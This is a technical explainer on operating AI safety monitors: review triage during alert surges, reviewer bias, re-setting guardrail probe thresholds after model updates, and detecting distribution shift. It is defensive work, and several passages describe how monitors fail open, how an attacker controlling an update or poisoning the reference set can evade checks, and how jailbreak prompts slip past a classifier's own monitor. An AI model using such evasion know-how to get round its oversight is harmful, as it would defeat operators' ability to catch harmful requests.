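The table below applies several responses to one day of the shock in the running example. It assumes that the operator can do 1,500 reviews without calling in reserves, that reviewers make no mistakes, and that unreviewed requests go through, except where noted.

| Response | Harmful requests stopped | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review in order of arrival | 59 | Victims of the harm that gets through |
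| Call in reserve staff for every alert | 375 | The operator, which pays for 8,070 extra reviews |
| Review the highest scores first | 205 | Victims of harmful requests with lower scores |
| Raise the threshold to 3.23 | 205 | Victims of harmful requests with lower scores |
| Review a random sample of 1,500 | 59 | Victims of the harm that gets through |
| Block every alert that nobody reviews | 375 | About 7,750 harmless customers |
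| Switch off the monitor | 0 | Victims of all 500 harmful requests |
| Suspend the service | 500 | All harmless customers, and the operator |

*Reserve staff* keep detection at its old level, but the operator has to train and pay people it rarely needs, and those people have to be free when the surge comes. A hospital could hardly have counted on spare nurses in April 2020. After the San Francisco outage, one city supervisor asked Waymo for a workforce that could expand in emergencies, and participants in a hearing discussed paying delivery companies such as DoorDash to help with stalled cars.

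*Ranking by score* more than triples the number of harmful requests that reviewers find, without extra staff. *Raising the threshold* to 3.23 lets them find the same requests, since it also leaves them with the 1,500 highest-scoring alerts. Ranking is more practical, though, because the operator doesn't need to know the new distribution of scores in advance, and the other alerts stay on record in case reviewers have time for them later.

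Scoring each case separately can still put cases in a poor order when they affect each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, observes that some robotaxis were blocking others during the outage, so clearing the gridlock could require moving particular cars first. Ranking each car's request separately would not account for this.

*Sampling* at random finds no more harm than working in order of arrival, but it helps the operator tell what kind of surge this is. Among 200 random alerts, about 55 are real on an ordinary day and about 8 during the shock. If attackers had caused the surge by sending many more harmful requests, the number of real alerts in the sample would rise. An operator could review a random sample of 200 each day and use the other 1,300 reviews for the alerts with the highest scores.

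A *safe default* determines what happens if no reviewer answers in time. If reviewers take alerts in order of arrival, blocking the requests they don't reach stops 316 more harmful requests but also turns away about 7,750 harmless ones, or roughly 25 for each harmful request. Blocking therefore does less harm overall only if an average harmful request does more than about 25 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a customer. If the operator lets the unreviewed requests through instead, an action cap can still limit the loss.

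The safety of a default can also depend on how many cases fall back on it at once. One car waiting at an intersection does little harm, but many can delay an ambulance. An operator who tests the default only on single cases would not discover this.

*Switching off* can mean turning off the monitor or suspending the underlying service. Michigan switched off its monitor and left patient care running. Waymo suspended its service but did not immediately cancel trips in progress, because its protocol was to take riders to their destinations. Switching off the monitor makes sense if people can find most of the harm without it, and suspending the service makes sense if customers have an alternative. Feng and colleagues recommend that hospitals set up dedicated units to watch over and revise their clinical AI, and to suspend it if its performance drops substantially. A hospital with such a unit does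 not have to work out during a surge who can make this decision.

### Reviewers' standards also move

The table assumes that reviewers judge alerts correctly, but the share of real cases in the queue affects their judgement. This share falls from 27% to 4% during the shock. In experiments, people have responded to such a fall in opposite ways.

In an experiment by Levari and colleagues (2018), participants saw one dot at a time, in colours ranging from blue to purple, and judged whether it was blue. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, describe the standard version, in which half of the dots are blue at first and fewer are later. As blue dots became rare, participants began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. Levari and colleagues found the same effect for threatening faces and unethical research proposals, and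 called it *prevalence-induced concept change*. A reviewer who behaved like this would start to confirm the kinds of alerts they had dismissed before the surge.

Participants in these experiments were not told whether they were right. When targets are rare and people get feedback after each answer, they usually become stricter about what counts as a target and miss more of the real ones. This is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in images of luggage. When targets were rare, people's ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly, but they demanded much more evidence before reporting one. This shift was larger in experiments that gave feedback on every trial.

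The effect may be smaller than it appears in the literature. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, because shifts were larger in smaller studies, and they could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Still, in some of the studies they review, misses rose from 10% to between 30% and 40%. If reviewers in the running example ranked alerts by score and then dismissed 35% of the real ones instead of 10%, they would stop 133 harmful requests a day instead of 185.

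Expertise reduces the shift but doesn't remove it. Lyu and colleagues asked novices and medical professionals to identify blasts, abnormal cells that often indicate blood cancer, in pictures of white blood cells. The share of blasts fell from 50% to 20% during each half of the experiment. Both groups became stricter when they received feedback, though the professionals changed less. Neither group changed much without feedback, so concept change did not appear in this more realistic task.

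Novices who did the half with feedback first also stayed strict in the next half, which had no feedback, even though 50% of the cells were blasts again. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, also reports persistent effects of prevalence and feedback. Reviewers may therefore go on dismissing too many alerts after a surge has ended, which would change the operator's policy in practice even if the threshold stayed the same.

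Operators can find out with *seeded test cases*, which are cases with a known answer that they mix into the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. Researchers have inserted positive cases into the normal workflow of medical experts in the same way. Two quantities from signal detection theory summarise the results. If H is the share of harmful seeds that reviewers flag, F is the share of harmless seeds that they flag, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

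sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

Sensitivity measures how well reviewers distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones, and a higher criterion means a stricter standard. Suppose an operator seeds 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases before the surge and the same numbers during it.

| Result | Harmful seeds flagged | Harmless seeds flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
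| Before the surge | 90 | 10 | 2.6 | 0 |
| During it, if standards have become stricter | 70 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| During it, if reviewers are rushed | 70 | 30 | 1.0 | 0 |

Reviewers miss 30 harmful seeds in each of the last two rows, but the remedies differ. Rushed reviewers need fewer cases or more time, while reviewers with a stricter standard need a reminder of what a harmful case looks like.

Seeding uses up reviews and changes what it measures. If 200 of the day's 1,500 reviews are seeds, half of them harmful, the share of harmful cases in the queue rises from 4% to about 10%. The operator can reduce this distortion by spreading the seeds over several days. The seeds should also resemble current traffic, because reviewers might catch last year's attacks but miss new ones.

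Seeded cases can correct reviewers' standard as well as measure it. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets in the long stretches that followed, when targets were rare and feedback was absent. An operator could start each shift by giving reviewers a short set of mostly harmful seeds, with the answers. But the correction can go too far, as in a test with mammograms where exaggerated feedback about misses led people to report too many cancers. An operator who exaggerated feedback about misses in the same way during a surge would wrongly block more customers.

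## Re-checking thresholds when the underlying model is updated

An operator usually knows when a new version of the model goes into service, whereas surges and attacks come without notice. So the operator can run the same prompts through the old and new versions and compare the scores, instead of looking for drift in live traffic.

Updates matter most for monitors that read the model's internal state. A *guardrail probe* is a linear classifier on a language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes at one of its layers while processing a prompt. If z is the list of activations, the probe's score is

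s = w · z + b

where the weights w and the offset b come from training on labelled prompts. Let T be the probe's threshold. Probes are cheap. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, puts the cost at a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, note that probes already guard some models in public use.

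After a model is updated, the same prompt produces different activations. If the operator doesn't change the probe, it applies weights and a threshold that were set using the previous model's activations.

### How the AUROC can hide the damage

Suppose that the monitor in the running example is a probe, and that an update moves all of its scores, harmless and harmful, by the same amount. For two normal distributions with equal spread and means d′ standard deviations apart, Tsatsos gives the formula

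AUROC = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal curve below x. The two groups in the example are three standard deviations apart, so the AUROC is Φ(2.12) = 0.983. Moving both groups together doesn't change their distance, so the AUROC stays the same.

| Update | AUROC | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Alerts a day | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% | 1,370 | 125 |
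| All scores rise by 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% | 9,670 | 24 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% | 230 | 314 |

When the scores rise, the probe *fails closed*, flagging many harmless requests it used to pass. When they fall, it *fails open*, letting through harm it used to catch.

An update can also change the spread of the scores. If harmless scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ after the update, the false-positive rate is

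P(Z ≥ (T − μ) ÷ σ)

A 1% threshold lies far out in the tail of the distribution, where small changes in the mean or spread have large effects on the rate. For example, with T = 2.326 and an unchanged mean, increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2 raises the rate from 1% to 2.6%.

Some large changes inside the model don't affect the probe, because its score depends only on movement along w. Tsatsos took probes from four base models (language models not yet trained to follow instructions) and tested them on two successors of each model. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC on the main test set changed by at most 0.027. The size of the rotation did not reliably predict whether a probe still worked.

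### What happened in 16 public updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how a probe's threshold performs after the underlying model is updated. They studied 16 updates of openly available models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained probes on the old model, set the threshold T to flag 1% of separate harmless prompts, and then applied the same probes and the same T to the new model. They tested two of the updates on two datasets each, for a total of 18 cases. Because the result depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold, they redrew the split between threshold-setting and test prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results.

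They call a threshold damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles (failing closed) or falls to half or less (failing open). Ten of the 18 cases failed closed, one failed open and seven stayed within the limits. The largest rise came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-following version, which raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. That would mean about 15,000 false alerts a day in the running example. The AUROC in this case fell by 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, and it changed by no more than that in any other case.

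Detection rose in all ten cases that failed closed, including from 40% to 79% in the Mistral case. The one case that failed open was a later update, from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-following model. Detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. One case is weak evidence of how often this happens. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar failure during fine-tuning. The frozen probe's scores for harmful and harmless responses both fell until it flagged no harmful responses, although the two groups remained separable.

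Shire and Kim worked in two phases with very different counts.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Mostly from a base model to its instruction-following version | Mostly new releases of instruction-following models, or later steps in their training |
| Input format | Raw prompt | Chat format, except for one base model |
| Choice of updates | No surviving written rule | Rule registered in advance |
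| Failed closed | 8 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Failed open | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The counts don't establish that turning a base model into a chat model does more damage than later updates, because the input format and the data also differ between the phases. The results also depend on how the activations are read. In a rerun that read them at the last position of the formatted prompt, instead of averaging over the user's message, no Phase 2 case failed closed, and one that had failed closed now failed open.

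An acceptable overall rate can also hide a problem for some users. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's overall false-positive rate was only 1.17 times its old value, but the probe flagged harmless prompts that sound dangerous 2.2 times as often. One such prompt is "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program.

A small update isn't necessarily safe either. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model on general instructions and on two sets of safety data. The safety data moved the false-positive rate five to seven times as far from its target as the general instructions did, measured on a logarithmic scale. With all three datasets, 25 training steps moved the rate further from its target than 400 did.

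### A check without new labels

An operator who monitored only the AUROC would have missed all of this. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) defines a big drop as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 and an operational failure as an AUROC below 0.70. None of the 18 cases met either criterion.

Shire and Kim propose a check that uses only the stored harmless prompts that originally set the threshold. The operator scores them with the old and new models and computes the mean and standard deviation of the scores before the update (μ₀, σ₀) and after it (μ₁, σ₁). The estimated change in the false-positive rate is then

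P(Z ≥ (T − μ₁) ÷ σ₁) ÷ P(Z ≥ (T − μ₀) ÷ σ₀)

The check raises a flag if this ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the running example, the ratio is 9.2 when all scores rise by 1 and 0.04 when they fall by 1.

The check was tested on probes at many layers of the Phase 1 models, 156 combinations in all. The false-positive rate had doubled or halved in about 103 of them.

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
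|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule based on Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts at or above T | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between the old and new score distributions, so it also flags changes that hardly affect the threshold. Counting how many stored prompts reach T works about as well as the estimate and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The percentages are less certain than they would be with 156 independent combinations, because many of the combinations are layers of the same model.

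Some of these findings are better supported than others. Shire and Kim registered 107 predictions as dated entries in their own repository, and 69 held. They label other results descriptive, often because they chose the analysis after seeing the scores. For example, they defined damage as a doubling or halving after the first Phase 1 scores existed.

| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| The threshold fails closed or open in 11 of 18 cases | Descriptive |
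| The estimated rate flags 91.8% of damaged combinations | Descriptive |
| Re-setting the threshold restores the false-positive rate in Phase 1 | Descriptive |
| The mean and spread of harmless scores account for the change in Phase 2 | Registered, held |
| Safety fine-tuning does more damage than general fine-tuning | Registered for one safety dataset, held |
| Damage grows with the number of training steps | Registered, not supported |
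| No single attacker who controls the update can evade both the AUROC rule and the estimated rate | Registered, refuted |

The test predicted the change in the rate from the mean and spread of the scores for 63 combinations of update and layer. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of them, but in only 17 of the 22 where the rate had clearly moved. Predictions from the mean alone were that close in 46 combinations, so the spread matters too. The test explains the damage but doesn't forecast it, because it uses the new model's scores for the same prompts.

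The rise from 1.01% to 15.12% is also descriptive, but it doesn't depend on the cutoff chosen for damage. It is enough to show that an operator can't assume the old threshold still works.

### Re-setting the threshold

If possible, the operator should make the repair before the new model receives live traffic:

1. Run the stored harmless prompts through the new model, apply the old probe, and count how many scores reach the old threshold.
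2. If the rate has moved too far, set a new threshold. For a 1% target and 1,000 prompts, this is the lowest score that at most 10 of them reach.
3. Run labelled harmful prompts through the new model and measure detection at the new threshold, separately for each type of harm.

In Shire and Kim's nine Phase 1 cases, re-setting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A single operator may be less lucky, because these are averages over many redraws. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of harmless cases needed to keep a rate p within a relative error r, with about 95% confidence:

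n ≈ 4 ÷ (r² × p)

A rate estimated at 1% from 1,000 prompts has a relative error of 63%, so the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 1.6%. Reducing the error to 25% takes 6,400 prompts. The 299 cases mentioned earlier are enough to certify a rate below 1%, but only if the threshold is above all their scores, which reduces detection.

At each release, Berlin's method recalibrates every possible threshold at once by converting the new model's scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 always means a false-positive rate of 1% and 0.5 always means 0.1%. An operator can then keep a rule such as "block above 0.5" through many updates. After calibration on 59,706 harmless credit card payments, the false-positive rate on other payments differed from its target by at most 2.3% of that target, for targets from 0.1% to 10%.

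### Why detection needs its own test

Steps 1 and 2 use only harmless prompts, so they can't show how the update changed the scores of harmful ones. In the running example, an update might raise every score by 1, or it might raise only the harmless prompts' scores by 1, as the earlier shock did. The stored harmless prompts get the same scores either way, so the operator sets the same new threshold, 3.326. Detection returns to 75% if every score rose, but falls to 37% if only the harmless prompts' scores did.

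Detection after the repair also varied in Shire and Kim's cases. It mostly stayed near or above its level before the update, but in the Mistral case with the largest rise, it was 40% before the update, 79% after the update at the old threshold, and about 35% at the new threshold. Re-setting the threshold in that case lost all of the extra detection, so an operator with spare reviewers might prefer a threshold between the old and new values.

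Duan's results suggest that losses can be larger after fine-tuning. Duan froze probes for four kinds of risk and tested them on two models after 12 types of update. For the probe that detects harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was 0.024, but the share of harmful requests it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. This comparison holds the false-positive rate fixed, so resetting the threshold would not recover the loss.

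A test set of 100 labelled harmful prompts is enough for step 3 to reveal a serious failure. If the true detection rate is 75%, the measured rate will usually be within about 9 points of it, so a fall to 37% would be obvious. The test prompts need to resemble the harmful prompts that the service receives. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another.

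Testing each type of harm separately catches losses that an average would hide. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and wants the probe to miss one category of harm. The attack succeeded on one of three categories, in three of five trials, without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. Testing the probe on labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed the loss every time. But Shire and Kim designed this check after scoring the attacks, and they did not test it against an attacker trying to get around it.

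### Protecting the reference set

The stored harmless prompts now determine how strict the monitor is. A corrupted reference set can undo the repair by producing a threshold that lets most harmful requests through. Shire and Kim therefore advise keeping the set where no attacker can write to it. An operator can take several practical precautions:

- Let only a few people change the set, and record every change.
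- Store a cryptographic hash of the approved version, and compare it with the file before each use.
- Have a person check new prompts before adding them.
- Keep the labelled harmful prompts secret and under separate access, so that one intruder can't alter both sets. A bad threshold will then show up as poor detection in step 3.

A locked set of prompts gradually becomes outdated. Berlin warns that changes in legitimate users' behaviour alter the real false-positive rate at every threshold. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only if the harmless prompts came from the population for which the operator had validated the threshold. The operator therefore needs to add recent prompts from time to time, which gives attackers a chance to insert their own. Human checks reduce this risk but take reviewers' time.

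Using unlabelled live traffic avoids the need for labels, but the threshold then depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the threshold at the same rank among traffic scores before and after an update. It worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, detection fell to between 20% and 32%, because the extra harmful requests raised the threshold.

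### When the probe itself has gone stale

If detection is still too low after step 3, a new threshold isn't enough. The operator can retrain the probe, but can try less demanding options first. Duan describes *realignment*, which learns a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's, using unlabelled prompts that both models have processed. The old probe then runs on the mapped activations. Realignment repaired all 111 stale combinations of probe and update in Duan's test, where a repair meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or getting it above 0.70.

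Those criteria don't include the threshold. When Shire and Kim realigned probes but kept the old threshold, the false-positive rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine Phase 1 cases with one type of map, and in six of the nine with another. After realigning a probe, an operator should therefore repeat all three steps.

Bakker and Louizos make the probe less dependent on any one model. They describe each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred fixed *anchor* prompts. A probe trained on these angles can be used on a model with a different number of layers or activations, after that model has processed the anchors once. On average, these probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance on a new model, and they held up better than standard probes after updates. Performance varied by task and model, and Bakker and Louizos report mainly AUROC,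 so an operator would have to set and test a threshold for each new model.

The type of update can help an operator decide which probes to examine most closely. In Duan's tests, 43% to 54% of probes had a big drop in AUROC after fine-tuning, compared with about 2% after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Probes for private information were the most fragile. Duan recommends revalidating probes after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization. But a stable AUROC doesn't show that the threshold is still right, and Shire and Kim didn't test quantization. Counting how many stored harmless prompts score above the threshold takes one pass through the new model, so it makes sense after quantization too.

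## Detecting shifts that nobody announces

Unlike model updates, new customers and attackers arrive without notice, so the operator has to look for their effects in live traffic. The operator can compare recent inputs or scores with older ones, which requires no labels, or check how often the system is wrong, which requires them.

### Watching scores or watching errors

Inputs and scores are easy to compare because the service already has them. But they can change without making the system worse. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas call such shifts benign and argue that a monitor should ignore them, since an alarm may lead to a needless expert review or retraining.

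Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look the same. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), in *MLDEMON*, give two reasons. If only P(Y | X) changes, the shift cannot be detected from the inputs. And inputs with many dimensions can change in more ways than a limited sample can reveal. Monitoring errors avoids both problems, but someone has to label the cases, and the labels may arrive late.

### Comparing new data with old

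The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic* measures how far two sets of scores differ:

1. Store a reference set of scores from a period when the system worked well.
2. Collect a window of recent scores.
3. For every score x, compute the share of reference scores at or below x, F_ref(x), and the same share for recent scores, F_new(x).
4. Find the largest gap between the two shares, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a limit.

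D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

In the running example, the shock that raised all harmless scores by 1 cuts the share of harmless scores at or below 0.5 from 69% to 31%, so D is about 0.38. If the reference distribution is known precisely, chance alone produces a gap above 1.36 ÷ √n in about 5% of samples of n scores. About 13 requests are therefore enough to detect this shock.

The attack that lowered harmful scores by 1 is much harder to detect. Only 0.5% of requests are harmful, so D is about 0.0019, and by the same formula detection takes roughly 500,000 requests, or five days of traffic. By then the monitor would have missed about 950 more harmful requests than usual. The KS statistic responds to changes in the bulk of the traffic, and the dangerous changes may be outside it.

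*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) extends the comparison to data with many dimensions, such as embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents its inputs. The operator first chooses a measure of similarity between two points x and y, often

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² ÷ 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on σ. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the recent set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

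If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. If similarity averages 0.8 within each set but only 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. To set an alarm limit, the operator can split the reference data at random 1,000 times and take the MMD² value that only 5% of the splits exceed. MMD can detect a change in the inputs that leaves the scores unchanged, but it doesn't show whether the change is harmful.

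### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to a single test. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Sliding windows overlap, so their results aren't independent, and the chance still grows with each test, but more slowly.

A *betting test* allows the operator to look after every case. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain it with an imaginary gambler who bets that the data have changed:

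1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each new case, the gambler chooses ε = −1, 0 or 1, using only earlier cases.
3. The operator adds the new score to the stored scores and computes p, the share that are higher than the new one, breaking ties at random. Without a shift, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
4. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + ε(p − 0.5).
5. The operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a limit c.

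Choosing ε = −1 is a bet on unusually high scores. If p is 0.1, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.4, and if p is 0.9, it shrinks by a factor of 0.6. Without a shift, the factor averages exactly 1, so no betting strategy can increase the expected wealth. By *Ville's inequality*, the wealth then has at most a 1 ÷ c chance of ever reaching c. With c = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

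During the shock in the running example, a gambler who always chose ε = −1 would gain about 23% per request and reach 100 after about 22 requests. A real test takes longer because the direction of the shift isn't known in advance, so the bets have to cover both rising and falling scores.

### A test on safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applied the KS statistic to the scores of four classifiers that detect unsafe prompts. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five altered collections, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or public jailbreaks. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. To set the alarm limit, Leong ran 50 streams without a shift and took the 97th percentile of the highest KS value from each. This limit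 accounts for repeated checks over streams of that length.

In 86.8% of the 800 runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream with no shift. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Every altered stream eventually triggered an alarm, so the other 13.2% of runs failed because of false alarms. For paraphrased prompts, the delay averaged 28 prompts with the DeBERTa classifier and 86 with ShieldGemma, but for prompts with an attack suffix, DeBERTa's delay was longer.

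These shifts were much easier to detect than many real ones, because the traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful in a single step. An alarm showed only that the scores had changed, not that the classifier had become less accurate. When Leong instead mixed a steady share of altered prompts into the traffic, the KS monitor detected them 80% of the time only once they made up 20% of traffic. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4%, but took about 930 prompts. Even 4% is eight times the harmful share in the running example.

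Some of the test collections were also flawed. In one, the software cut prompts off after 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 examples. In a separate test with 22 prompts that had fooled DeBERTa, a monitor of DeBERTa's own scores failed in 38 of 40 runs because most of the prompts scored like safe ones.

Leong also tested harmless traffic that was more varied than the data used to set the alarm. With prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm on representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. This test covered one classifier, but it gives operators a good reason to set alarm limits using traffic as varied as their own.

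### What a sample of labels can show

Suppose an AI system sorts a company's emails, and the operator wants its error rate to stay below 20%. People check a random sample of 200 decisions and find 20 errors. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives an upper bound on the true error rate that holds with probability 1 − δ:

upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

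- 200 labels: 10% + 8.7% = 18.7%
- 100 labels: 10% + 12.2% = 22.2%

With 100 labels, the bound exceeds the 20% limit even though nothing has shifted and the observed error rate is the same. A surge in alerts that keeps reviewers from labelling could therefore also set off an error alarm. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound because it holds for any loss between 0 and 1. If each decision is either right or wrong, an exact binomial calculation gives tighter bounds of about 14% and 16%.

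The operator also has to decide what an alarm should mean. An alarm that goes off when the upper bound on the error rate exceeds 20% means the operator can no longer show that the system is good enough, while one that goes off when the lower bound exceeds 20% means there is evidence that it isn't. With Hoeffding's inequality and 200 labels, the second alarm doesn't go off until the observed error rate reaches 28.7%.

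Either bound has a 5% chance of being wrong at each check, so an operator who checks repeatedly needs a wider one. For 52 weekly checks, the operator can divide the 5% by 52, which increases the margin with 200 labels from 8.7 to 13.2 points and raises the upper bound to 23.2%. Bringing it back to 20% takes 348 labels a week. If the number of checks has no fixed limit, the operator needs an *anytime-valid* bound, which holds at all times simultaneously. The operator can build one by giving each later check a smaller share of the 5%.

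The sample must be random, so the operator can't use labels from reviewed alerts. But random samples are a poor way to study rare harm. In the running example, 200 random requests contain one harmful request on average, which is far too few to estimate the detection rate. The operator would have to sample more of the high-scoring requests and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

Large increases in error take less time to detect. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), Shekhar and Ramdas show that their method's expected detection delay is inversely related to the increase in the system's average loss.

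### Getting by with fewer labels

*Prediction-powered risk monitoring* combines a few human labels with many labels from another model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the human labels to correct the other model's bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate = model-judged error rate on unlabelled cases + (true error rate − model-judged error rate on labelled cases)

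Suppose the judging model finds errors in 8% of 1,500 unlabelled answers. On 100 labelled answers, people find errors in 10% and the model in 7%. The estimated error rate is 8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%. The correction removes the model's bias on average, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a less accurate model saves less time.

The method raises an alarm when an anytime-valid lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the error rate before deployment, plus a tolerance. Zhang and colleagues tested it with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. For an image classifier under growing noise, the true error rate passed the limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 using only the human labels. A monitor without any labels never raised one. For a language model answering questions,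 the true error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using only the human labels.

These gains are modest, and by default the tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so an operator who wanted a lower chance would wait longer for an alarm. An error rate averaged since deployment also reacts slowly in an old service. If the error rate is 10% for 100 weeks and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 33 weeks to reach 15%. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for lasting deterioration, not brief shocks.

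*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) estimates a model's errors in production, where labels are missing, and raises an alarm when high estimates become significantly more common. This suits services that never receive labels, but Zhang and colleagues object that such methods depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check.

An operator can also choose when to request labels. Ginart and colleagues request a small, steady stream of expert labels and increase it when the inputs look unusual. The steady stream is needed because a shift that leaves the inputs unchanged would never trigger a check based on inputs alone. Across eight data streams, including emails and Australian weather records, their method gave a better overall trade-off between the number of labels and the accuracy of the estimates than labelling on a schedule or only after an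 input alarm.

### Ignoring harmless shifts

*WATCH* is designed to adapt to mild changes in the inputs while still detecting harmful ones. It runs two betting tests at once. One uses only the inputs, while the main test uses the model's errors and so needs the true outcome for each case.

When the input test reaches a first limit, WATCH begins to reweight the stored cases to match the new traffic. If young adults have become twice as common among a hospital's patients, for example, each stored young adult counts about twice as much as before. The main test then compares new errors with the reweighted ones. Prinster and colleagues illustrate the possible results with a model that predicts sepsis:

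| Input test | Main test | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild change in inputs | More young adults, whose risk is easier to predict |
| Alarm | Alarm | Inputs too different from the stored cases | Much older patients than before |
| No alarm | Alarm | Change in P(Y \| X) | A new microbe that is especially severe in children |

In an experiment with medical spending data, the inputs changed after the 500th of 3,000 cases, but the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. An ordinary betting test raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. In a test with brightened images, WATCH raised an alarm only at the most severe of the three brightness levels.

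Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with a method that tracks errors directly, testing how quickly each detected harmful changes in P(Y | X). When both methods had to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, the average delay across three datasets ranged from 116 to 190 cases for WATCH and from 537 to 803 for the other method. WATCH's advantage was much smaller under a looser requirement, that false alarms be 20,000 cases apart on average, with delays of 102 to 156 cases for WATCH and 111 to 193 for the other method.

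The main test can also raise an alarm because WATCH has estimated the weights badly, even if the predictions are still good. Because the test uses true outcomes, any delay in getting them adds to the detection delay. Earlier versions of the paper also left out an assumption that the false-alarm guarantee requires, but Prinster and colleagues report that it holds in the setting they tested, so the omission doesn't affect their experimental results.

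### Monitoring many groups at once

An average error rate can hide harm to one group of users, so operators often track a separate rate for each group, or *slice*. Each added slice raises the chance of a false alarm, especially if analysts always look at whichever slice seems worst.

Shihab and Habib (2026), in *The Cost of Adaptivity*, measured this with an image classifier and ten slices, one for each class of image. They added increasing noise to the second half of a stream of 20,000 images, which raised the average error rate from 38.5% to 77.8%. Over 200 runs, they compared a naive confidence band, valid for one slice at one time chosen in advance, with a band valid for all slices at all times.

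| Band | Runs with a false alarm before the noise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 200 of 200 | First false alarm at a median of step 318.5 |
| Valid for all slices and times | 0 of 200 | Detected the noise in every run, after a median of 7,156 steps |

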